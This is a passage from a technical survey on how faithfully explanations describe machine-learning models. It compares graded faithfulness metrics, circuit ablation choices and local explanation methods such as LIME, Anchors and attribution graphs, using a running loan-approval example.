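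They also point out that the weights and code of an openly released model are already a completely faithful explanation of it. A small language model with seven billion parameters of eight bits each has 56 billion bits of weights. Someone who read English nonstop would take in about four billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about 14 years. The weights are therefore too long to be an interpretable explanation, but a shorter exact description may exist.

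Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They make an exception for cases where a simpler surrogate can replace the model, possibly with worse performance. Rudin thinks that in high-stakes decisions the replacement often performs just as well. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet three rules based on age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. But no comparably small program is known to write good text.

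### The same outputs by another process

Both mathematical results compare outputs. An explanation with zero error may still reach the model's outputs by different steps, as with the two sorting programs. Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate that uses race can imitate such a model's predictions fairly well while misstating what the model computes.

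An accurate account of the network's steps may also take more than K(f) bits, since the network may not compute its function in the shortest way. If so, the gap theorem understates the difficulty. Suzuki and Wang suggest adding the network's internal activity to its output, so that an explanation has to predict both. The result then depends on how much of that activity the explanation must cover. Describing every neuron's value would take far longer than describing the few intermediate results that decide a loan.

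### When small decision trees come close

An explanation may be useful without being exact, so it also matters how complex it must be to come close. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study this for yes/no models, using decision trees built from a set of simple tests. A tree's complexity is its depth, the largest number of tests on any path, and its error is the probability that it disagrees with the model. They require low error under every distribution of inputs, so choosing easy inputs can't make a poor explanation look good.

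They assume that the stock of tests has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of points the tests can split in every possible way. Exactly one of the following then holds for a given model:

- Under some distributions, no tree gets below a certain error, whatever its depth.
- Trees can get as close as desired under every distribution, but no limit on their depth follows from the accuracy alone.
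- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate these cases with a model that accepts the points inside a circle. If the tree's tests look only at a point's horizontal position, they cannot separate a point inside the circle from one outside it on the same vertical line. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle with a polygon, but the polygon needs more sides the closer the inputs lie to the edge. As with the companies, excluding some inputs makes an exact explanation possible. If no inputs fall in a thin ring around the edge, the polygon's sides can fit within that ring, and a tree of fixed depth classifies every remaining point correctly.

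The proof rules out intermediate cases, in which each gain in accuracy requires a little more depth. Suppose that trees of some fixed depth can beat a coin toss by a fixed margin under every distribution. Then, by a theorem from game theory, any finite set of inputs has a mixture of such trees in which a clear majority is right about each input. A fixed-size sample from the mixture can decide by majority vote, and a single deeper tree can compute that vote. If no depth beats the coin toss by that margin under every distribution, Bressan and colleagues construct a distribution for which no fixed depth is enough. For richer sets of tests, they show that halving the error adds at most a fixed number of levels, and they leave open whether those extra levels are necessary.

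High accuracy therefore doesn't always require a deeper tree, though a highly accurate tree can still make mistakes. In another of their examples, the inputs are whole numbers and the model accepts only 0. Each test checks whether a number lies between 1 and some limit n. The input is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A single test with n = 20 is wrong only for numbers above 20, which occur less than once in two million cases, and a larger n makes errors even rarer. But no finite tree is right about every number, because 0 and a large enough number always give the same test results.

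The loan model belongs to the third case, since a tree of depth four that tests income, debt, history and employment in turn reproduces it exactly. Every model with 20 yes/no features also belongs there, since a tree of depth 20 or less can reproduce it. But a tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 end points, too many for anyone to read. The fixed depth in the theorem depends on the model and the tests, and may be far too large for a person to follow. Bressan and colleagues prove the same three-way division for other measures of complexity, such as the size of a logical circuit, where the fixed limit can be just as large. They prove only that suitable trees exist, and do not study how much data or computation it takes to find them.

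## The case for degrees of faithfulness

If faithfulness is all-or-nothing, a decision tree that errs once in two million cases is as unfaithful as a random guess. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such judgments unproductive because they expect every explanation method to fail eventually. They liken a strictly faithful explanation to a unicorn and propose that researchers instead ask whether a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice.

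They suggest two ways to answer. One is to grade a method for each model and task, since it might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. The other is to find regions of the input space, such as a group of similar inputs or even a single input, where people can rely on the method although it fails elsewhere. Only the first requires a scale, because a method can meet a strict standard of fidelity within a region. For example, the two-feature loan rule gives the model's result for 15 of the 16 applicants, so a lender who knows which 15 can use it for them.

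Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition of graded faithfulness as a challenge to the field, including the threshold for "sufficiently" faithful. They also asked for a measure of both the extent and the likelihood of faithfulness, but these can rank explanations differently. One explanation may be slightly wrong about every input and another exactly right about all but one, and their proposal doesn't determine which is more faithful.

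Usefulness cannot serve as the scale either. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works. Usefulness can help set a threshold, but the scale has to measure something about the model.

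Researchers now commonly describe faithfulness in degrees. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat it as a continuum. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* shows why this approach appeals to them. Its circuits improve substantially on earlier ones with equally fine-grained parts, but an all-or-nothing view would not count this improvement, because the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation.

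### Three graded scores

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, tests a list of importance scores. A tester changes the input, uses the list to predict how much the output will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change. Write φ for the importance scores, u for the change to the input, and x − u for the changed input. Then

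infidelity = E[(φ·u − (f(x) − f(x − u)))²],

where φ·u multiplies each feature's change by its importance and adds up the results. The average runs over changes u drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. Lower is better.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two scores for explanations that select a set R of words or other features. If s is the model's confidence in its original answer,

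sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

If the model bases its decision on the selected words, its confidence should stay high when it is given only those words, so a low sufficiency score is good. Its confidence should fall when those words are removed, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. When an explanation ranks words instead of selecting them, DeYoung and colleagues compute the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

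On film reviews, LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random rankings. A pass-or-fail test would probably reject all three and hide these differences. DeYoung and colleagues still call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

The sufficiency score tests only one way of filling in the features outside R, so R can get a perfect score without being a sufficient reason. Suppose removing a feature of a loan applicant means setting it to "no". The model refuses an applicant with four noes, so a lender could explain any refusal with an empty list and get a perfect score of 0.

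### Scores that disagree

Measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale, and critics object that the available scales contradict one another. The loan model illustrates the problem. Suppose it outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and two explanations are given for the approved applicant who has all four features. Explanation A assigns an importance of 0.9 to income and 0.1 to credit history, while Explanation B assigns 0.5 each to income and debt.

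Suppose the tester removes one feature at a time, each equally often. Removing income turns the approval into a refusal, a change of 1. Removing any other feature changes nothing, because one route to approval remains. With the features in the order income, debt, history, employment, the infidelity of A is

((0.9 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² + (0 − 0)²) / 4 = 0.005,

and the infidelity of B is

((0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² + (0 − 0)² + (0 − 0)²) / 4 = 0.125.

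So A is better. But if the tester removes two features at a time, debt matters, because an applicant who loses low debt along with either history or employment no longer qualifies. A gives debt no importance, so B does better on this test. B also does better on sufficiency. If only the top two features of each explanation remain, B's pair, income and low debt, still secures the loan, but A's pair, income and a long history, does not.

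| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one feature removed | 0.005 | 0.125 | A |
| Infidelity, two features removed | 0.307 | 0.167 | B |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 1 | 0 | B |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 1 | 1 | tie |

Yeh and colleagues proved that the tester's choice of changes to the input can determine which explanation has the lowest infidelity. If the tester changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, it is the gradient. If the tester removes whole features one at a time, it is the list of resulting drops in the output. Under a certain weighting of groups of features, it is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes infidelity as a standard metric that tests robustness to noise under one distribution of changes and feature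 removal under another.

For the approved applicant, sufficiency and comprehensiveness never rank two explanations in opposite orders, because any set of features that secures the loan includes income, and removing income always leads to refusal. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) includes a constructed model on which sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity all conflict. The model has four yes/no features and an output from 0 to 20, and the infidelity test removes one feature at a time.

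| Importance of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation in the top row gives the exact drop in output from removing each feature alone, but ranks last on the other two scores.

Faithfulness scores can also rank explanation methods differently on real classifiers. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain why a network classified a one-line film review as positive. LIME ranked first on a score that counts how many of the top-ranked words a tester must delete to reverse the decision, but last on sufficiency.

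Chan and colleagues tested six faithfulness scores by checking how often each one rated an explanation method's output higher than random importance values. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best. This shows that a score can distinguish an explanation from noise, but not that it ranks two serious explanations correctly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would be circular, because it would require knowing in advance which explanation is more faithful.

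A good score may also reflect the test more than the explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether it has received a full text, only the explanation's words, or the text without them. The program returns the original classifier's answer for full texts and whatever confidence gives the best score for fragments. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 while the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the best real method without it. The entire gain comes from the classifier's behaviour on fragments, which it would not receive in normal use.

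### Three choices behind each score

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight existing scores in this form and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. One of the eight is faithfulness correlation, which checks whether removing a group of features has a larger effect when the group's total importance is higher.

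| Score | Altered inputs | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | drawn from a chosen distribution | squared gap between predicted and actual change | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features replaced, all of one size | actual change, paired with the group's total importance | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | fall in the output (larger is better) | none, as there is one comparison |
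| Sufficiency | all other features removed | fall in the output (smaller is better) | none, as there is one comparison |

Some scores differ in only one respect. The area over the perturbation curve, used for image classifiers, measures the drop in the model's output, as comprehensiveness does. But it perturbs more and more of the top-ranked regions and averages the drops, whereas comprehensiveness removes one fixed set.

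### How ablation choices change circuit scores

The framework of Shanklin and colleagues covers tests that change a model's input. Tests of circuits intervene inside the model, which involves further choices, such as what replaces the output of an ablated part. In the loan model built from two parts, suppose a researcher claims that the debt part alone explains the decisions about people with high incomes. Mean ablation and zero ablation of the history-and-employment part both leave the two-feature rule, which has a fidelity of 93.75%. Another common method, resampling, replaces the part's output with its output for another applicant. A quarter of the time that output is 1, and the ablated model then approves everyone with a high income and agrees with the full model on only 13 of the 16 applicants, which lowers the average agreement to 90.6%.

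Miller and colleagues list six choices of this kind, including whether to replace whole components or single connections, what to insert, and whether to insert it at every word or only at some. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Its discoverers had measured how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of this preference. With other reasonable settings, the score rose above 100% or fell below 0%. Miller's team was especially concerned that the setting closest to the discoverers' hypothesis gave a median well over 100%, which means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does.

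The faithfulness score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model favors the right name by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit favors it by 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100%. Dividing for each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

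Miller and colleagues argue that these differences are more than measurement error, because the ablation partly determines the task. Their example is a tiny network compiled from a known program that outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. The network uses one of its connections only for the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resampling replaces it with the same positions from another text, so the circuit works without the connection. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this network because researchers had compared their results, which relied on resampling, with the circuit required under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead compared them with the circuit required under resampling, all three methods had recovered it perfectly.

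Researchers still have not agreed on which values to substitute when they ablate parts of a model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses resampling, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments, though it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats them with means. The choice can determine whether a circuit scores well. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates its circuits by inserting activity from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, its circuits for one task scored 0.00 in two language models, while a circuit for the same task in a third model still scored 0.92.

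### When a score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the better faithfulness score. Their main score was the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, averaged over 100 prompts. They judged which circuit was better by counting how often each circuit's answers matched the full model's on 100 new prompts, always using resampling. For one task, they counted acceptable answers instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts.

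The team compared circuits that automatic search methods found for four tasks in small language models. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, ACDC tries removing connections one by one, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. For each type of ablation, the table shows the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in agreement with the full model from following the score, in percentage points.

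| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, the score misranks 13% to 24% of pairs, but the average shortfall is two points or less, so most of these mistakes are between circuits of similar quality. Zero ablation can make the score much less reliable. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made their own candidates by randomly swapping connections in and out of a published circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. The score under zero ablation misranked 53.4% of these pairs, no better than chance, with an average shortfall of 25.5 points.

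Using a different formula does not solve the problem. Two other common scores misranked the discovered circuits about as often, and in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons the worse circuit scored better on all three.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the inserted activity, which puts a circuit under conditions that never occur in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's activity on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that made the score rank the better circuit first, and the correction held on prompts they had not used in the search. This is good evidence for their explanation, although they tried up to 50 restorations per pair. They also concede that the restored activity may supply information the circuit could not compute.

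The study does not show that the scores picked the wrong mechanism. Its standard for the better circuit is itself a graded fidelity score that depends on one type of ablation, and Geng and colleagues note that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism behind them. The two measures can also differ without either being wrong. A tiny shift in probability can change the model's answer when two answers are almost tied, while a much larger shift may not change it when one answer is far ahead. Some of the misranking is therefore another disagreement between two scales.

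### Whether disagreement defeats the graded view

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement does not discredit faithfulness as a concept. The scores they studied all require the model's behaviour to bear out what the explanation claims. But a list of features leaves the claim unclear. "Income and credit history" could mean that the applicant would lose the loan without these two features, or that they are enough to secure it. For the applicant who has all four features, the first claim is true and the second is false. Someone has to choose the claim, the alternatives to test it against and how strictly it must hold. Shanklin and colleagues think the explanation's form, purpose and governing rules can justify these choices, and they try this out on the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants.

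Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the demand for faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They studied models that select words from a text and then classify the text using only those words. Researchers had regarded the selected words as a faithful explanation by construction, since the classifier sees nothing else. But the selection can reveal the answer, for example by taking words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones.

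Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict such a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On one set of film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier may therefore have relied on the positions, and the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't rule this out. But a reader who sees the selected words will assume that their meaning mattered.

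The reply by Shanklin and colleagues answers the charge of contradiction, because sufficiency and single-feature infidelity test different claims. They rank explanations A and B in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. The strict view depends on similar choices, since researchers who compute sufficient reasons for images must decide how far the other pixels may change. Pass-or-fail tests also disagree with each other. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two such tests on explanations written by four language models. On one dataset of commonsense questions, the tests gave different results for 48% of the explanations, averaged over the models.

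But the reply supports only a limited kind of degree. "94% faithful" means little until someone states the choices behind the number, and two explanations may have no overall ranking. If explanation A scores higher on one justified measure and explanation B on another, neither is more faithful unless the purpose favours one of the measures. The purpose may not favour either, and even for credit notices Shanklin and colleagues could justify only some of the choices. A developer could also run several tests and report only the most favourable result, which is harder if the developer has to name the test in advance.

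Even when researchers agree on the claim, a test may not measure it. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that would inflate the scores regardless of what the selected words were supposed to show.

Jacovi and Goldberg's threshold is also unsettled. People who agree to measure the two-feature loan rule by its 93.75% fidelity may still disagree about whether that is enough. A bank estimating how many loans the model will approve might accept a rule that is wrong about one applicant in 16, but an applicant whose outcome it predicts wrongly might not.

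## The case for judging an explanation at its own input

Most people who ask for an explanation want to know about one decision. For example, the loan model approves the applicant with a high income, high debt, a long credit history and a job. The two-feature rule correctly predicts the model's decisions for the other 15 kinds of applicant, but it predicts a refusal for this one, so it is useless to them. On the local view, an explanation of this approval is faithful if it is right about this applicant and others much like them, even if it is wrong about everyone else.

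*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In its example, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use this list to judge the prediction without knowing how the software treats other patients.

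A model that is too complex to explain everywhere may be simple near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call this "zooming in". One of their examples is a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Its overall behaviour is too complex to describe briefly, but short rules cover single cases. For example, it labels "play" as a verb after a pronoun ("I play") and as a noun after a determiner ("a play").

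### Rao's theorem on local explanations

Rao gives this idea a mathematical form. Let N(x₀) be a neighbourhood of the input x₀. The local explanation error is the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve inside the neighbourhood:

ε_local(k, x₀) = inf sup d(f(x), g(x)), with the sup over x in N(x₀) and the inf over g with K(g) ≤ k.

For the same k, the smallest worst-case error within the neighbourhood is never larger than the smallest worst-case error over all inputs, because an explanation's largest error inside the neighbourhood cannot exceed its largest error anywhere. An explanation's average error, however, can be larger near one input than over all inputs. For example, the two-feature loan rule has a low average error overall but is wrong about the applicant approved despite high debt.

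Rao then claims that local explanations of smooth models are very short. Suppose the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them, and the neighbourhood is a ball of radius r. According to the theorem, the complexity needed to keep every error within δ grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ. The proof begins with an explanation that always gives the output at x₀. For any x in the ball,

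|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ L · ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ L · r,

so this constant is accurate enough if r is at most δ/L.

For a larger ball, Rao divides it into about (Lr/δ)^d smaller balls, where d is the number of features, and describes a program that finds the right small ball and returns its constant. But the program has to store every constant, and the proof doesn't count them. With 16 features and a ball ten times too wide for one constant, there could be about 10¹⁶ constants. The proof therefore works only for neighbourhoods so small that one constant is enough.

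An explanation of that kind is accurate but gives almost no information. It includes no features, so an applicant learns only that anyone almost identical would get almost the same score. A useful local explanation has to cover a neighbourhood wide enough for the output to change, and a model is not guaranteed to be simple across a neighbourhood that wide.

### LIME

LIME balances local accuracy against simplicity. For an input x, it chooses the explanation

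ξ(x) = argmin [L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)], over all g in G,

where "argmin" means the g that makes the sum smallest. G is a family of simple models, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L (no longer the smoothness constant) measures how badly g fits the model f near x. For linear explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues use

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/s²).

The sum runs over sampled variations z of the input, D is a distance, and s sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variation at distance s counts 37% as much as the input itself, and one at distance 2s counts less than 2% as much.

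To explain a text classifier's decision, LIME removes random words from the text, runs the classifier on each shortened version, then picks a limited number of words and fits a weight for each. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. LIME's explanation of one decision revealed a fault in the whole classifier by giving high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

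Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the model on the sampled variations of the input, and showing the user that estimate. Users also can't tell from a LIME explanation where it stops applying. In their later paper, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to count as positive there too.

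### Precision and coverage

The Anchor method addresses this problem by giving a rule, called an anchor, that applies only to inputs that meet all its conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues measure a rule A by two probabilities:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A),

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A),

where z is a random variation of the input. The method looks for a rule whose precision is, with high confidence, above a threshold such as 95%, and prefers the one with the widest coverage.

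In practice it starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that raises precision most. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally likely, it would build the following rules for the applicant approved despite high debt.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 62.5% | 50% |
| High income, long history | 75% | 25% |
| High income, long history, employed | 100% | 12.5% |

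The method stops at the third rule with a threshold of 95%, but at 75% it could stop at the second, which is wrong only about applicants with high debt and no job.

On data from an online lender, one anchor for a large set of boosted trees was that the model predicts a bad loan when the credit score is 649 or less. Another was that it predicts a good loan when the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan amount is between $5,400 and $10,000. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations.

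A precision of 95% still allows counterexamples, which is why so many anchors could fail the strict audit by Ignatiev and colleagues. The precision is also an average over sampled variations, so it may be lower on inputs that occur in practice.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues extend the idea of precision to other kinds of explanation. They measure two properties at an input x, using a distribution of the inputs that arise in practice:

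- Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation as x also has the same output.
- Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which x's explanation applies has the same output, even if that input was given a different explanation.

An anchor's sufficiency is the same as its precision. Sufficiency can differ from consistency. Suppose the lender explains the approval despite high debt by "high income and long history", and gives this explanation to no other kind of applicant. Everyone who receives the explanation is approved, so its consistency is 100%. But it applies to four kinds of applicant, and the model refuses one of them, so its sufficiency is 75%.

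A lender could always get perfect consistency by giving every applicant a different explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that testing can verify an unknown explanation system's faithfulness only if its explanations compress the inputs in some way, for instance by covering many inputs with one explanation. So even a local standard requires explanations that more than one input can share.

Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, is perfectly consistent. Its feature scores add up to the model's output minus a fixed constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. LIME has no such guarantee. It may simplify two inputs to the same list of words and give them the same explanation even though the model's outputs for them differ. Dasgupta and colleagues don't measure the sufficiency of either method, because it is unclear which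 other inputs a list of weights applies to.

### Relevance error

Probabilistic explanations relax the idea of a sufficient reason in a similar way. If S is the set of features that the explanation names, its relevance error is

P(f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z has the same values as x on S).

A sufficient reason has a relevance error of zero over the inputs that can occur. For the applicant approved despite high debt, 75% of cases with the same income and history are approved, so fixing those two features gives a relevance error of 25%. Fixing employment as well reduces the error to zero. The lender can limit the number of features and minimise the error, or limit the error and minimise the number of features.

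A list of features isn't enough to explain some decisions. In an example from Koriche and colleagues, a borrower is charged 8% interest. An explanation that names only debt and credit history leaves out that the low debt took three percentage points off the rate while the short history added eleven. They therefore use linear explanations with a weight for each feature. The relevance error of such an explanation is the average squared gap between f(z) and f(x), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, over inputs z with the same weighted sum as x. For yes/no decisions, this is again the probability that such an input gets a different decision from x.

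### Explanations that fit the neighbourhood but miss the input

Minimising relevance error directly is very hard for neural networks, because it requires searching over sets of features and counting the matching inputs for each set. Methods such as LIME instead minimise fidelity error, the average difference between the explanation's outputs and the model's. The resulting explanation can fit the neighbourhood well but be wrong about the input at its centre.

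The loan model shows how. Write +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, for both the features and the decision. If all 16 kinds of applicant count equally, the best linear fit with a constant and two features is

0.625 · (high income) + 0.375 · (low debt) − 0.375.

For the applicant approved despite high debt, the formula gives 0.625 − 0.375 − 0.375 = −0.125, which is a refusal. The formula leads to the same decisions as the two-feature rule, so it is wrong only for this applicant, whose approval it is supposed to explain.

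Koriche and colleagues rule this out by requiring that w · x = f(x), so that the weights w reproduce the model's output exactly at the input. They call this anchoring, though it is unrelated to the Anchor method. With three weights, one anchored explanation of the approval is

(2/3) · (high income) + (1/6) · (long history) + (1/6) · (employed),

which equals 1 for this applicant. Its scaled fidelity error over all 16 kinds of applicant is 0.146, compared with 0.082 for the unanchored formula. But an applicant can score 1 only by having all three features, and the model approves everyone who does, so the relevance error is zero. The unanchored formula has a relevance error of 75%, because it gives the same score to everyone with a high income and high debt, and the model refuses three of those four kinds of applicant. (Four other anchored choices fit equally well, with relevance errors of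 25% or 50%.)

Anchoring also connects the two errors mathematically. Suppose each feature of a random neighbour z independently keeps its value from x with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). At σ = 0 all inputs are equally likely, and a larger σ keeps the neighbours closer to x. Then for any anchored explanation with at most k weights,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k · fidelity error.

To prove this, let A be the set of inputs with the same weighted sum as x. An anchored explanation outputs f(x) on all of A, so its average error there is the relevance error. The fidelity error averages over all inputs, including those in A, so it is at least P(A) times the relevance error. Dividing by P(A) gives the bound, because A contains every input that agrees with x on the weighted features, and the probability of such an input is at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k.

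With five weights, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3, so the bound is most useful in narrow neighbourhoods. It works in one direction only, since an explanation can have a low relevance error and still fit the rest of the neighbourhood badly. But the bound holds at each input. Koriche and colleagues contrast it with an earlier result by Blanc, Lange and Tan, which guarantees relevance only on average over random inputs.

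They compared their method with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 datasets. They explained ten decisions per dataset, using five weights and σ = 1. LIME's explanation differed from the model's output at the input in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 yes/no cases, the difference was more than half the distance between the two classes. The table shows results for four of the datasets.

| What the model predicts | Fidelity error: LIME | Fidelity error: anchored | Relevance error: LIME | Relevance error: anchored |
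|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Heart disease | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.124 | 0.070 |

LIME often fits the neighbourhood slightly better because it doesn't have to match the model at the input. But its relevance error was higher than that of anchored explanations on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. The individual figures are uncertain because each dataset had only ten decisions, and on the reoffending data LIME's errors varied by more than their average. The consistent direction across datasets is stronger evidence than any single figure. More data didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where the team varied the sample size, anchored explanations based on 100 samples had lower relevance errors than LIME's based on 100,000.

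### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, add error terms inside their replacement network for a language model. Like anchoring, these terms force an exact match on one prompt. The team compares the corrected network to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

The explanation they draw from this corrected network is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes directly to another, and the contributions arriving at a node add up to its input. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features that promote that word's first letter in the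 right position.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. It also leaves out why the model moved information from one word to another, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

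Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt and passes through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from words or features, averaged across nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

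Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error, and the feature gets half of its input from a word and half from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 67%.

Errors multiply along a path in the replacement score, while the completeness score gives credit for partly explained steps. Both scores describe the corrected network and don't test whether the original model works the same way.

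### Choosing the neighbourhood

Critics object that nothing about an input determines how large its neighbourhood should be. Potyka and colleagues point out that a local fidelity score depends on both the neighbourhood and how the tester samples from it. One of their examples is a detector that reacts to how far a measurement is from zero in either direction. At −0.5, raising the measurement a little lowers the output, so a negative score for the measurement is correct, and it stays correct for any change smaller than 1. At −0.01, a negative score is correct only for changes smaller than 0.02, so no fixed radius suits both inputs.

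The choice can also change which features an explanation names, even for the same model and applicant. For the applicant approved despite high debt, the best two-feature fit with all 16 kinds of applicant weighted equally uses income and debt, and predicts a refusal. At σ = 1, where each feature has a 27% chance of changing, the best fit uses income and either history or employment, and predicts an approval, with a score of 0.53.

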